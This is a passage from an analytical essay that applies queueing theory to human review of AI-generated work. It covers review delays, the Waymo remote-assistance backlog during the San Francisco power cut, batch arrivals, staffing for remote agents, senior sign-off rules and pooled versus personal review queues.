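The order of service causes the collapse. If the reviewer took the newest offer first, nearly all of the 10 approvals an hour would be useful and the excess would expire unopened. Throwing away expired offers, or turning away 2 of every 12 offers on arrival, would also keep useful approvals near 10 an hour.

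*A Combined LIFO-Priority Scheme for Overload Control of E-commerce Web Servers* reports an experiment comparing service in order of arrival with service newest first. A web server with room for fifty requests received more than it could handle and turned away about 13% of them. When the time limit was long enough for requests to wait through the queue, the order hardly mattered, and the server completed 86.7% in order of arrival and 84.4% newest first. When the limit was too short for that, it completed 21.9% in order of arrival and 81.0% newest first. The drawback of newest-first service is that a request pushed to the back may never be served.

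Most approvals don't expire as sharply as a web request. A code change, for example, goes stale gradually as other changes alter the code it was written for. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu and Karthik, 2026) found that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository. When one of two overlapping requests is merged, the other may conflict with it and need repair, and may then need another review. This suggests that a slow gate can create extra repair and review work, although the study measured only overlap and conflicts between pairs, not how the risk grows with waiting time.

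Reviewers may also respond to overload in ways that hide it. *Congestion and Complexity Costs in a Plant with Fixed Resources*, a paper on factory accounting, models a plant where workers always meet the schedule by rushing, so overload causes defects instead of delays. Rushing at an approval gate would lower the cost per review. Reviewers may instead keep their standards and check a smaller share of the output. In an example from *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), software checks a fifth of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 40%, but the cost of each check does not change.

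### A model with two routes

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can reduce the human time per task and still lengthen a stable queue, even without overload. They call this gap between task speed and delay the "variance wedge".

Tasks arrive at random at a rate λ, and a team supplies C hours of human attention per hour. The team can do a task manually or have AI draft it. The draft itself takes no human time, so the human time on the AI route is

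T = r + MR

Here r is the time a person spends reviewing the draft. M is 1 if an error gets past the reviewer and 0 if not, and R is the time people later spend fixing it. If an error gets past the reviewer with probability p, people spend an average of r + p × (mean of R) on each draft. A longer review raises r and lowers p.

Putting either route into the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives

Wq = λE[T²] / (2C(C − λE[T]))

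where E[T] is the average human time and E[T²] is the average of its square. This is the earlier formula in another form. AI lowers E[T], which shortens the wait, but a few very long repairs can raise E[T²], which lengthens it. Write s for the average time on the AI route divided by the average manual time, and ρ for the utilization if people did everything manually. As long as both routes are stable, AI lengthens the wait when

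(1 + cA²)/(1 + cH²) > (1/s²) × (1 − sρ)/(1 − ρ)

The left side measures how much more irregular the work becomes, where cA² and cH² are the squared coefficients of variation for the AI and manual routes. The right side measures the benefit of the time saved. The last factor on the right is 1 when the manual desk is idle and grows without limit as the desk approaches full utilization, so a busy team can tolerate much more irregularity than a quiet one.

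### The numbers in their example

In Bartolucci and Vivo's calibration, a manual task takes an hour on average with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10, so manual times vary little. On the AI route, review takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review. Each escaped error adds 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the squared coefficient of variation rises to 1.25. At $60 an hour, AI lowers the cost of a task from $60 to $51.

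The table applies the formula with C = 1, which means one person who is always available. All times are in hours.

| Tasks per hour | Manual wait | AI wait | Manual wait plus work | AI wait plus work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.75 | 2.74 | 2.60 |
| 0.9 | 4.95 | 3.11 | 5.95 | 3.96 |
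| 1.1 | grows without limit | 13.8 | grows without limit | 14.6 |

The cheaper AI route has a 29% longer wait when tasks arrive at 0.5 an hour, but a wait more than a third shorter at 0.9 an hour. The waits are equal at about 0.76, so in this example AI lengthens the wait only at less busy desks, where tasks arrive more slowly than that.

The last two columns make the wedge look less important. AI adds at most about 10 minutes to the average wait here and saves 9 minutes of work on the average task, so the average task, including repairs, finishes at most about a minute later. Other numbers can produce a much bigger effect, as the 600-minute errors did, but the effect depends on repairs being both rare and very long.

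### All or nothing

In the model, the team can also send a share x of its tasks to AI and do the rest manually. Bartolucci and Vivo prove that, in their basic model, the shortest stable wait always comes from sending either as many tasks as possible to AI or as few as possible.

This is because E[T] and E[T²] are both weighted averages of the two routes, so each changes linearly with x. The wait is a ratio of two linear functions of x, so it either rises or falls across the whole range. At 0.5 tasks an hour, an even split gives a wait of 0.63 hours, which is longer than with all manual tasks and shorter than with all AI tasks.

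This result depends on choosing the tasks for AI blindly. Suppose that half the tasks are routine and their drafts never contain an escaped error, while 30% of the drafts for the other half do. The average error rate is still 15%, and sending everything to AI gives the same waits as before. But if the team can tell the two kinds apart and sends only the routine half to AI, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour falls to 0.27 hours, far below the wait at either extreme. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it falls to 0.93 hours. Bartolucci and Vivo accept that partial adoption makes sense when tasks differ, and in most offices they surely do, so I would not read the proof as advice to use AI for every task or none.

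### When AI can rescue an overloaded desk

If manual work alone would overload the team, AI can make the queue stable only under a condition on average times:

r + p × (mean of R) < average manual time

AI drafting raises capacity only if review and expected rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand, however fast the draft is produced. In the calibration, a draft takes seconds and a review takes half an hour, and capacity rises from 1 task an hour to 1.18 once repairs are counted. A manager who overlooked repairs might expect it to double to 2. If more than 21% of drafts contained an escaped error, the AI route would take longer than manual work and capacity would fall.

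The condition also gives the share of tasks AI must draft to keep the queue stable. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the manual team falls behind, and the queue is stable only if AI drafts more than 61% of the tasks. Waits are still very long just above that share, so a sensible manager would have AI draft well over 61%. At 1.2 tasks an hour, no share is enough, because the work takes 1.02 hours of attention per hour even when AI drafts every task.

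Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the condition is only as accurate as the measurement of rework. If customers or another department deal with the errors, the team will record only half an hour per task. Rework can also be missed when errors take time to appear. A team that adopts AI in January and doesn't see the errors until March could take on 1.5 tasks an hour, keep up comfortably for two months, and then find that it needs 1.275 hours of attention per hour.

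### How well the wedge survives outside the model

The stability condition depends only on averages, so it holds for almost any pattern of work. The wedge is less robust because it depends on how the model represents the team, repairs and the irregularity of manual work.

The model treats the whole team as one fast worker. Five reviewers would together finish a 2-hour-20-minute repair in 28 minutes, whereas in a real team one person would do the repair while the other four handled other items. With exponential service times, items wait about a quarter as long with five reviewers as with the single fast worker at 50% utilization, and about 85% as long at 90%. The simplification is therefore least accurate when utilization is low, which is where the wedge appears. *Note sur les temps de service résiduels dans les systèmes type M/G/c* (2008) adds that with several servers, the wait depends on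 more than the mean and coefficient of variation of service times.

The model also adds repair time to the original task, as if the reviewer found the error immediately and fixed it before starting another task. If repairs come back later, at scattered times, the long blocks of work become shorter. At 0.5 tasks an hour, a new task on the AI route would then wait 0.55 hours, the same as under manual work. Since 15% of tasks wait a second time, the total wait is 0.64 hours per task, compared with 0.71 in the original model. The total waits for the AI and manual routes become equal at about 0.69 tasks an hour instead of 0.76.

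The calibration also assumes that manual task times vary little, with a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10. *Diffusion approximation for efficiency-driven queues* (2015) cites records from an Israeli call centre where this measure ranged from 1.54 to 5.83 across different months. Phone calls are not document reviews, but those values are far above 0.10. If the manual figure were above 0.63 and nothing else changed, AI would shorten the wait at every load. In practice, other figures would probably change too, because a task that takes unusually long by hand may also take unusually long to review or repair.

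GDPval's figures allow a rough check with numbers that are less hypothetical. Suppose the times for reviewing and redoing a task are both proportional to its size. An AI-drafted task then takes 27% of its manual time if the expert accepts the draft and 127% if not. AI lengthens the wait, according to the formula, only if manual utilization is below about 9%. At 80% manual utilization, AI cuts the wait by nearly a third, although it saves only 12% of the human time. Rejection is so common here that it adds little irregularity. But GDPval assumes that review catches every bad draft, so this check leaves out the escaped errors that produce the wedge.

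Another partial comparison comes from a randomized study by METR, which tests AI systems, of 246 programming tasks by 16 developers using early-2025 AI tools. In Lijo's reanalysis, times were only slightly more spread out when AI was allowed, with a standard deviation of 0.66 on the logarithmic scale against 0.60. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the extra spread alone would lengthen waits by about 8%, whereas the spread in Bartolucci and Vivo's calibration would roughly double them. But AI also made the average task longer in the METR study, so it can't show what happens when AI makes tasks cheaper. The tools have also improved a great deal since then.

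Public records of pull requests are closer to the model in shape, with a peak of quick cases and a long tail. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7% of merged agent-written requests merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also found two groups, with 28.3% merging almost immediately and the rest going through a longer process. However, the model's peak consists of drafts that someone reviewed for half an hour, while many of the quick merges on GitHub drew no review. The GitHub figures are also elapsed times, which include process delays and reviewers' absences, as *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) notes.

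### Data that would test it

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameters for illustration and did not fit them to a real team. A fair test would need records of when tasks arrived, how many hours reviewers had available, and how many minutes of human attention each task received, with every later repair linked to the draft that caused it. The records would also have to cover a long period. If one draft in a hundred leads to a very long repair, a sample of 100 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no such draft, and the human time per task on the AI route would then look both low and consistent.

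Randomly assigning individual tasks to AI or manual work would give a good estimate of the two distributions of human time, but not of the wedge, because both kinds of task would share one backlog. To compare waits, a company would have to randomly assign whole teams and follow them through quiet and busy months. The model predicts longer waits for the AI teams than for the manual teams when the load is light, and shorter waits when it is heavy. A constant difference in either direction across the full range of loads would be evidence against the calibration. If a team outside the experiment had to do some of the repairs, the result would be impossible to interpret.

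## A burst of requests from driverless cars

Most of the formulas so far assume that items arrive at random and independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco ran into the same problem within a few hours, and many stood in the road waiting for remote staff to answer.

### The evening of the power cut

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to about a third of the city. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city.

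Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a person to confirm before it crosses. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the outage, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It attributes the trouble to a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog and delayed the answers.

At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo product director testified that the cars had few problems in the early hours. Requests then built up towards evening and response times lengthened, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a newspaper report, covers the next few hours using the mayor's text messages. At 5:46 p.m. he told Waymo's chief executive that one of her cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and began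 parking its cars or sending them back to depots. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive replied that the places he had listed had been clear since before seven. Meanwhile, the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the outage area between noon and 11 p.m., so there was an average of about two long stops per car. Some reports mistake 1,593 for the number of stalled cars.

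CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports a competing explanation, that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. That would be a broken connection rather than a queue. Waymo's account of the outage doesn't mention a network failure, although it would have been a more convenient excuse than the company's own slow answers, so the queue is the likelier main cause. How the queue developed is unknown, because Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the response times. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also declined at the hearing to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

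### What the remote staff decide

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. They answer specific questions from a car's driving system, which can use or reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a specialist team based in the United States could move a stopped car.

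This is a weaker form of approval than at the refund desk, where the reviewer's decision is final. The difference doesn't affect the queue, because a car that stands still until it gets the advice it asked for is waiting at an approval gate.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The ratio may have been different on the night of the outage. Some agents work in the Philippines, which alarmed San Francisco supervisors. Waymo puts the median one-way delay on the connection from abroad at a quarter of a second, so a delay of several minutes must have another cause, such as the wait for a free agent.

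The outage led to several inquiries. Two California regulators said they were looking into it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance, including how often people intervene. His office later published the results and called on the federal road safety regulator to investigate.

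### Why the average load is a poor guide

Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals, or about 1,470 an hour if almost all the crossings came in the nearly five hours before the company suspended service. If every crossing had needed a confirmation that took an agent one minute, the work would have kept about 25 agents busy. With 70 on duty, utilization would have been about 35%, far too low to explain the delays.

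The answers may have taken much longer than a minute (at three minutes each, utilization would have been 105%), or fewer agents may have been available. But a backlog can form even when average utilization is well below 100% if the requests come close together, and Waymo says they did.

Requests come close together when they share a cause. Suppose that each of 800 cars has a 5% chance of asking for help in a given ten-minute period. If the cars ask independently, about 40 will ask, and the number will rarely be above 60. Suppose instead that all 800 ask if a certain event happens, that none ask otherwise, and that the event has a 5% chance of happening. Each car is just as likely to ask as before and the average is still 40, but the agents face either 0 requests or 800. Such arrivals are correlated, because when one car asks, the others are more likely to be asking too.

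Averaging over a longer period hides the problem even more. A support centre that can answer 600 requests an hour and normally gets 300 has a utilization of 50%. A single hour with 1,000 requests would raise its average utilization for a 30-day month to only 50.2%. A forecast that assumes random arrivals would also miss that hour, because the hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 17, which puts 1,000 about 40 standard deviations above the average.

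### The backlog as a flow

In a surge this large, random variation matters so little that the queue can be modelled as a continuous flow. During the hour of the surge, 1,000 requests arrive and 600 leave, so 400 are left waiting. If requests then arrive at 300 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 300 an hour and clears in 80 minutes.

A car that asks at the end of the surge has 400 requests ahead of it and waits 40 minutes. One that asks half an hour later, when arrivals are back to normal, waits 25 minutes. The average wait over the whole 140 minutes is 20 minutes. On an ordinary day, if requests arrived at random and 20 agents took an average of two minutes per answer, the average wait would be less than a tenth of a second.

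The flow calculation assumes that the agents keep answering 600 requests an hour and that every answer frees a car. Neither was certain in San Francisco. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before others could move. If a quarter of the answers during the recovery go to cars that remain stuck and must send another request, only 450 requests an hour leave the queue for good, and the backlog takes 160 minutes to clear instead of 80. First-come, first-served is a poor rule in this situation, and Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first.

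### Batches that keep coming

Power cuts are rare, but AI agents can produce bursts routinely. Suppose the refund agent processes complaints in batches and releases 20 drafts at once when each batch finishes. Batches finish at random times, on average two and a half hours apart, so the reviewer still gets 8 drafts an hour.

The average number at the gate follows from the same reasoning as the delay curve. A batch of b drafts arrives at a random moment, so it finds L drafts at the gate on average. The average draft in the batch also has (b − 1)/2 drafts from its own batch ahead of it. With exponential service times,

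W = (L + (b − 1)/2 + 1) / μ

Combining this with Little's law gives

L = ρ(1 + b) / (2(1 − ρ))

At 80% utilization, an average of 4 drafts are waiting or under review when drafts arrive one at a time, and 42 when they arrive in batches of 20. In both cases the reviewer does the same amount of work and each draft costs $6 to review. The table gives the average wait before review starts, again with 6-minute reviews.

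| Utilization | Single drafts | Batches of 5 | Batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 s | 14 min | 1 h 4 min |
| 50% | 6 min | 30 min | 2 h |
| 80% | 24 min | 1 h 24 min | 5 h 9 min |
| 90% | 54 min | 2 h 54 min | 10 h 24 min |

The top row differs most from the earlier delay curve, where drafts arrived one at a time and a nearly idle reviewer meant almost no wait. When drafts arrive in batches of 20, a draft waits an average of 57 minutes just for the drafts ahead of it in its own batch, even if the reviewer was idle beforehand.

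Kingman's approximation gives 8 hours for batches of 20 at 80% utilization. This estimate is too high because the approximation assumes that the gaps between arrivals are independent, while here each long gap comes after exactly nineteen gaps of zero.

### Staffing for batches

In *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2019), Daw, Hampshire and Pender study how many agents a support centre needs when requests come in batches. They consider a system in which an uncertain car simulates many possible futures and sends each one to a different remote agent, creating a batch of jobs. They aim for enough agents that all of them are busy only 0.1% of the time.

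They find that the number of agents must grow in proportion to the size of the batches, but less than in proportion to how often batches arrive. An approximation they offer as a guide to intuition shows why. It sets the number of agents at the average number busy plus a safety margin of about 3.1 standard deviations. With an average service time of one minute, it gives these values:

| Arrivals per minute | Agents busy on average | Agents needed |
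|---|---|---|
| 100 single requests | 100 | 131 |
| 200 single requests | 200 | 244 |
| 5 batches of 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 batches of 20 | 200 | 342 |
| 5 batches of 40 | 200 | 398 |

Doubling the number of single requests raises the margin from 31 agents to only 44. Two independent streams of requests seldom surge at the same moment, so most of the spare agents can serve both. Doubling the number of batches works the same way. But doubling the size of each batch doubles the margin, because the additional requests always arrive at the same moment as the others, so the fluctuations double along with the average.

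A manager who counted 100 requests a minute and overlooked the batches would hire 131 agents. By the same approximation, demand would exceed that number about 17% of the time instead of 0.1%. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as a higher rate of single arrivals always leads to understaffing.

They also estimate staffing for whole metropolitan areas, assuming every car there is driverless. Los Angeles has 2.1 times as many miles driven as Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many agents, who would be busy 84% of the time, compared with 75% in Minneapolis. Los Angeles would need fewer agents per mile because it has more moments of uncertainty, which the model assumes are independent.

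A power cut breaks that assumption. If Waymo doubled its fleet in San Francisco, each power cut would bring about twice as many requests at once, and Waymo would need twice as many staff to handle them. If it instead expanded to a city with a separate power supply, the two cities could share reserve staff because they would rarely lose power on the same evening. A worldwide pool of agents makes sense for this reason, although about a third of Waymo's cars were in San Francisco, so a power cut there could still affect a large share of the fleet.

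The 0.1% target allows nearly nine hours a year with every agent busy, and those hours could all fall on one day. A centre could therefore meet the target for the year and still fail in every power cut.

### What each remedy gives up

The centre that received 1,000 requests in an hour can be used to compare remedies. Total waiting is the sum of the hours that each request waits at the gate.

| Change | Largest backlog | Time to clear after the surge hour | Total waiting at the gate |
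|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 80 min | 467 h |
| Half as many agents again, from minute 60 | 400 | 40 min | 333 h |
| Half as many agents again, from minute 30 | 250 | 25 min | 215 h |
| A fifth fewer requests in the surge | 200 | 40 min | 167 h |
| The 700 extra requests spread over two hours | 100 | 80 min | 117 h |

Spreading requests over time gives the best figure in the last column because that column excludes the 350 hours that held requests wait before reaching the gate. The total wait is still 467 hours, and the last answer comes no sooner. Spreading helps if the line itself does harm, or if the work can start earlier. For example, if the refund agent drafted each refund when the complaint came in, it would avoid the batches without delaying any requests. A car at a junction cannot postpone its request. Waymo could prevent later requests only by suspending rides, and it would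 lose those trips.

On-call reviewers shorten the wait, but they cost money in quiet months, and about half their benefit here disappears if they start thirty minutes later. Waymo couldn't easily borrow untrained people either, since it requires its agents to hold driving licences and pass background checks. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. On-call staff who need half an hour to log in can't help meet a state law that gave robotaxi companies until July 2026 to ensure that first responders can reach a person on the hotline within 30 seconds.

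A safe default reduces the harm done by waiting without shortening the wait. For a refund, the default is simple, because the money stays put until someone approves the payment. Driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, as the autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but hundreds can block a city. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services that day, with one ambulance delayed for 40 minutes. Pulling over before asking would be safer, but a car can do this only if it recognizes the problem early enough and finds room at the kerb. Another possible default is to let the car cross if no answer comes within a set time, such as 30 seconds. That limits the wait, but cars would cross without approval most often when the staff are busiest.

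Reducing the number of requests per event shrinks the backlog disproportionately, because only the requests in excess of capacity accumulate. Cutting requests by a fifth halves the largest backlog and reduces total waiting by almost two thirds. Waymo's main technical change was to reduce requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it now gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

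In exchange, the company gives up some human checks on individual crossings, and a mistake in the outage information or the new crossing rule could affect hundreds of cars on the same evening. As an intermediate option, one agent could confirm that the signals at a junction are dark, and every car there could use that answer. Twenty requests would then need one review, but nobody would check whether the junction was clear when the twentieth car crossed.

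## Who may approve: shared queues and senior-only sign-off

In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted code changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both the newspaper's report, which drew on internal briefs and emails, and Amazon's reply that it has no such requirement.

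The scope of the supposed rule is unclear too. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* described it as covering all AI-assisted changes. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company said it was inaccurate that every such change needs a senior engineer's approval. Amazon went further on its own website, saying that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It also said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

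A second measure is better documented. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review each change to about 335 critical systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an internal note on plans for "controlled friction" in the most critical parts of Amazon's store. The reset ended in June 2026 unless Amazon extended it.

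A senior sign-off rule reduces the number of people who may review a change, while a two-reviewer rule keeps everyone eligible but doubles the number of reviews each change needs, which doubles utilization. Neither rule helps with changes that bypass the gate. NDTV reports that, according to Amazon's documents, a change that an engineer deployed without the formal approval process caused one of the outages, in which Amazon lost 6.3 million orders.

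None of these accounts says how long changes waited for approval before or after March. The delays below therefore come from theory.

### Ten reviewers and one queue

Suppose the refund shop now has ten reviewers, and its agents send them 80 drafts an hour. If software assigns the drafts at random to ten personal queues, each reviewer gets 8 an hour and has a utilization of 80%. By the delay curve, the average draft waits four service times, or 24 minutes. If all ten reviewers take drafts from one shared queue, the average wait is 0.20 service times, or 74 seconds.

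On average, two of the ten reviewers are idle whether they have personal queues or share one. With personal queues, an average of 32 drafts are waiting, and for 89% of the day at least one reviewer is idle while a draft waits for somebody else. With a shared queue, a draft waits only when all ten reviewers are busy, and an average of 1.6 drafts are waiting.

The formula behind these numbers is named after Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone traffic. It assumes random arrivals, exponential service times and c equally fast reviewers, each of whom can handle any item. The work keeps a = λ/μ reviewers busy on average (8 in this example). In a steady state, the gate goes from k − 1 drafts to k as often as it goes back. Drafts arrive at rate λ and k busy reviewers finish them at rate kμ, so for k up to c, having k drafts at the gate is a/k times as likely as having k −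 1. Beyond c drafts, all the reviewers are already busy, so each count is ρ = a/c times as likely as the one before.

The probability of waiting, C, is the share of these likelihoods that belongs to states with every reviewer busy:

C = A / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + A), where A = a^c/c! × 1/(1 − ρ)

This is the Erlang C formula. While everyone is busy, the pool finishes cμ drafts an hour, as one reviewer c times as fast would. A draft that has to wait therefore waits 1/(cμ − λ) on average, and the average over all drafts is

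Wq = C / (cμ − λ)

For three seniors at 80% utilization, the offered load a is 2.4. The terms for states with at least one free senior add up to 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28, and the term for all seniors being busy, A, is 2.304/0.2 = 11.52. The probability that a request has to wait is therefore C = 11.52/(6.28 + 11.52) = 0.65, and the average wait is 0.65/(3 − 2.4) = 1.08 service times. The table compares pools of different sizes at the same utilization.

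| Reviewers sharing a queue | Chance of waiting | Mean wait of drafts that wait, in service times | Mean wait of all drafts, in service times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 71% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.7 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 55% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 41% | 0.5 | 0.20 |

The chance of waiting only halves between the first row and the last. Most of the gain comes from the third column, because when all ten reviewers in a pool are busy, one of them finishes a review every tenth of a service time on average. Merging the queues of just two reviewers achieves much of the gain, cutting the average wait by more than half.

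### When only three of the ten may approve

At equal utilization, drafts wait about five times as long for three senior reviewers as for a pool of ten. But requiring senior sign-off would usually raise utilization too. If three of the ten reviewers are senior and every draft needs one of them, those three must do work that kept eight people busy, and their utilization is 267%.

The result therefore depends on how much of the work needs senior sign-off. Suppose the seniors review only that work and the other seven reviewers handle the rest. The last column assumes half-hour reviews, which is closer to the length of a software review than a refund review.

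| Share of drafts needing a senior | Seniors' utilization | Mean wait, in service times | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 0.20 | 6 min |
| 25% | 67% | 0.44 | 13 min |
| 30% | 80% | 1.08 | 32 min |
| 35% | 93% | 4.4 | 2 h 11 min |
| 37.5% or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the share of drafts that need senior sign-off from 25% to 35% makes the wait for a senior ten times as long. If the rule covers "AI-assisted" changes, the share can rise through this range as engineers use more AI, without anyone amending the rule. At the company that doubled its pull requests, about 90% of them carried an AI label by April 2026.

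In this example, seniors could still sign off everything if each sign-off took less than 37.5% of the time of a full review, or about 11 minutes instead of 30. That might be reasonable when a colleague has already reviewed the change in full. Without that first review, the rule would put the most experienced people under the most pressure to skim.

The split lengthens the average wait even when the load is balanced. At 30%, both groups are at 80% utilization, and the average wait over all drafts is 0.57 service times. It would be 0.20 if the same ten people handled the same work as a single pool.

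Computer Weekly's *Die versteckte Steuer auf jeden KI-generierten Merge Request*, a German opinion piece, describes such a concentration at one of its author's clients. The developers who knew the systems best had such long review queues that reviewing became their main job, and mid-level colleagues could not stand in for them on critical changes. This is an anecdote without figures, but the article's advice to measure cycle time separately for each reviewer is useful. If three senior reviewers have a two-hour queue and the other seven reviewers have none, the company-wide average will look healthy.

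### How much slack a small team needs

For a pool with random arrivals, a rule of thumb gives the number of reviewers needed for a chosen chance of waiting:

c ≈ a + β√a

This is the staffing formula for remote car agents without its correction for batches. The standard deviation is √a here, and β sets the size of the safety margin. With β = 1, between a quarter and a third of items have to wait:

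| Reviewers kept busy by the work | Reviewers needed | Utilization | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 28% |
| 16 | 20 | 80% | 26% |
| 100 | 110 | 91% | 24% |

Spare staff grow with the square root of the work, so a team with a hundred times as much work needs only ten times as many spare people. Splitting the team loses this saving. In the third row, four separate teams, each with a quarter of the work, would need 24 reviewers in total instead of 20.

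A small expert team therefore needs more idle time than a large pool to respond as quickly. Three seniors match the average wait of ten pooled reviewers at 80% utilization only if their own utilization is about 54%. If a department sets one utilization target for everybody, its slowest approvals will come from the experts, who handle the changes it considers most dangerous.

An absence also affects small teams more. If one of the ten pooled reviewers is away, utilization rises from 80% to 89% and the average wait rises from 0.20 to 0.65 service times. If one of three seniors at 80% utilization is away, work arrives at 120% of the other two's capacity, and the backlog grows until the third returns.

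### Physicians with their own patients

In the models so far, reviewers work at the same speed whichever queue they serve. Real people may not, and *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) provides good evidence of this from a northern California hospital's emergency department, where two to five physicians at a time covered 41 beds. Under the pooled system, patients were assigned a physician only when they reached a bed. In August 2008, part of the department began assigning each patient to a physician at triage, the first assessment on arrival, so each physician had their own queue in the waiting room.

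In the later journal version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, a before-and-after comparison with a control group shows that average stays fell by 17% and average waits by 9% after the switch, although the Erlang C formula predicts longer waits. An average patient of medium severity spent 39 fewer minutes in the department, including 4 fewer minutes of waiting.

So about nine-tenths of the saving came after the wait, in a part of the visit whose length is fixed in pooling theory. Even if the formula is right about how personal queues affect waiting at a given speed, the hospital would still save time overall because its physicians' patients moved through faster. Quicker discharges also free beds, which could explain why the wait itself fell.

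Song and colleagues attribute the change to ownership, based on interviews and observation. A physician with assigned beds and a visible list of patients could hurry a scan along, and the physician's own patient would be the next to benefit. Their 2013 paper also discusses social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into shared work. A physician near the end of a shift in the pooled system had a reason to slow down, since a colleague would then get the next patient. Song and colleagues also checked whether the physicians had skimped on care and found no sign of it.

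This is limited evidence against pools in general because it comes from one hospital, and both systems there had to divide patients fairly among physicians. A pool that balances the number of patients per physician may not give the next patient to whoever is free first, and it would then lose some of the advantage in the formula.

The size of the team matters as well. At 80% utilization, suppose reviewers with personal queues work faster than reviewers in a pool. To make the total time at the gate equal, they would have to cut their service time by 14% in a team of two, by 22% in a team of three and by 39% in a team of ten. A gain on the scale of the hospital's could justify personal queues for two reviewers, but hardly for ten. (The comparison is loose, since a patient's stay includes tests and treatment by other people.)

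Faster reviewing is also a less certain benefit at an approval gate. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which busy bank employees skipped steps when approving loans, and the bank's profits suffered. Reviewers who can see a long queue of their own have the same temptation, so a gate with individual queues needs an independent check on what reviewers approve.

### Reviewers who do not know the work

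In a pool, the next free reviewer takes the next item, whether or not they know the project. Getting to know a project takes time, and AI may have made it harder. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who compared their reviewing before and after AI-assisted coding, more agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. In the survey, 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

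These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not compare pooled reviewers with assigned ones. But a reviewer who discussed the design last week has less to work out than a stranger to the project, and small differences matter in a busy pool. Take ten reviewers who would be at 80% utilization if they knew every project:

| Extra time per review in the pool | Utilization | Mean wait, in original service times |
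|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 96% | 2.6 |
| 25% | 100% | grows without limit |

With personal queues and familiar work, the average wait is 4 service times at any of these levels. The pool has a shorter wait even when unfamiliarity adds 20% to each review. At 25%, the pool has no steady state, while the personal queues remain stable. Pooling makes better use of reviewers' spare time, but the extra time they spend on unfamiliar work leaves less of it.

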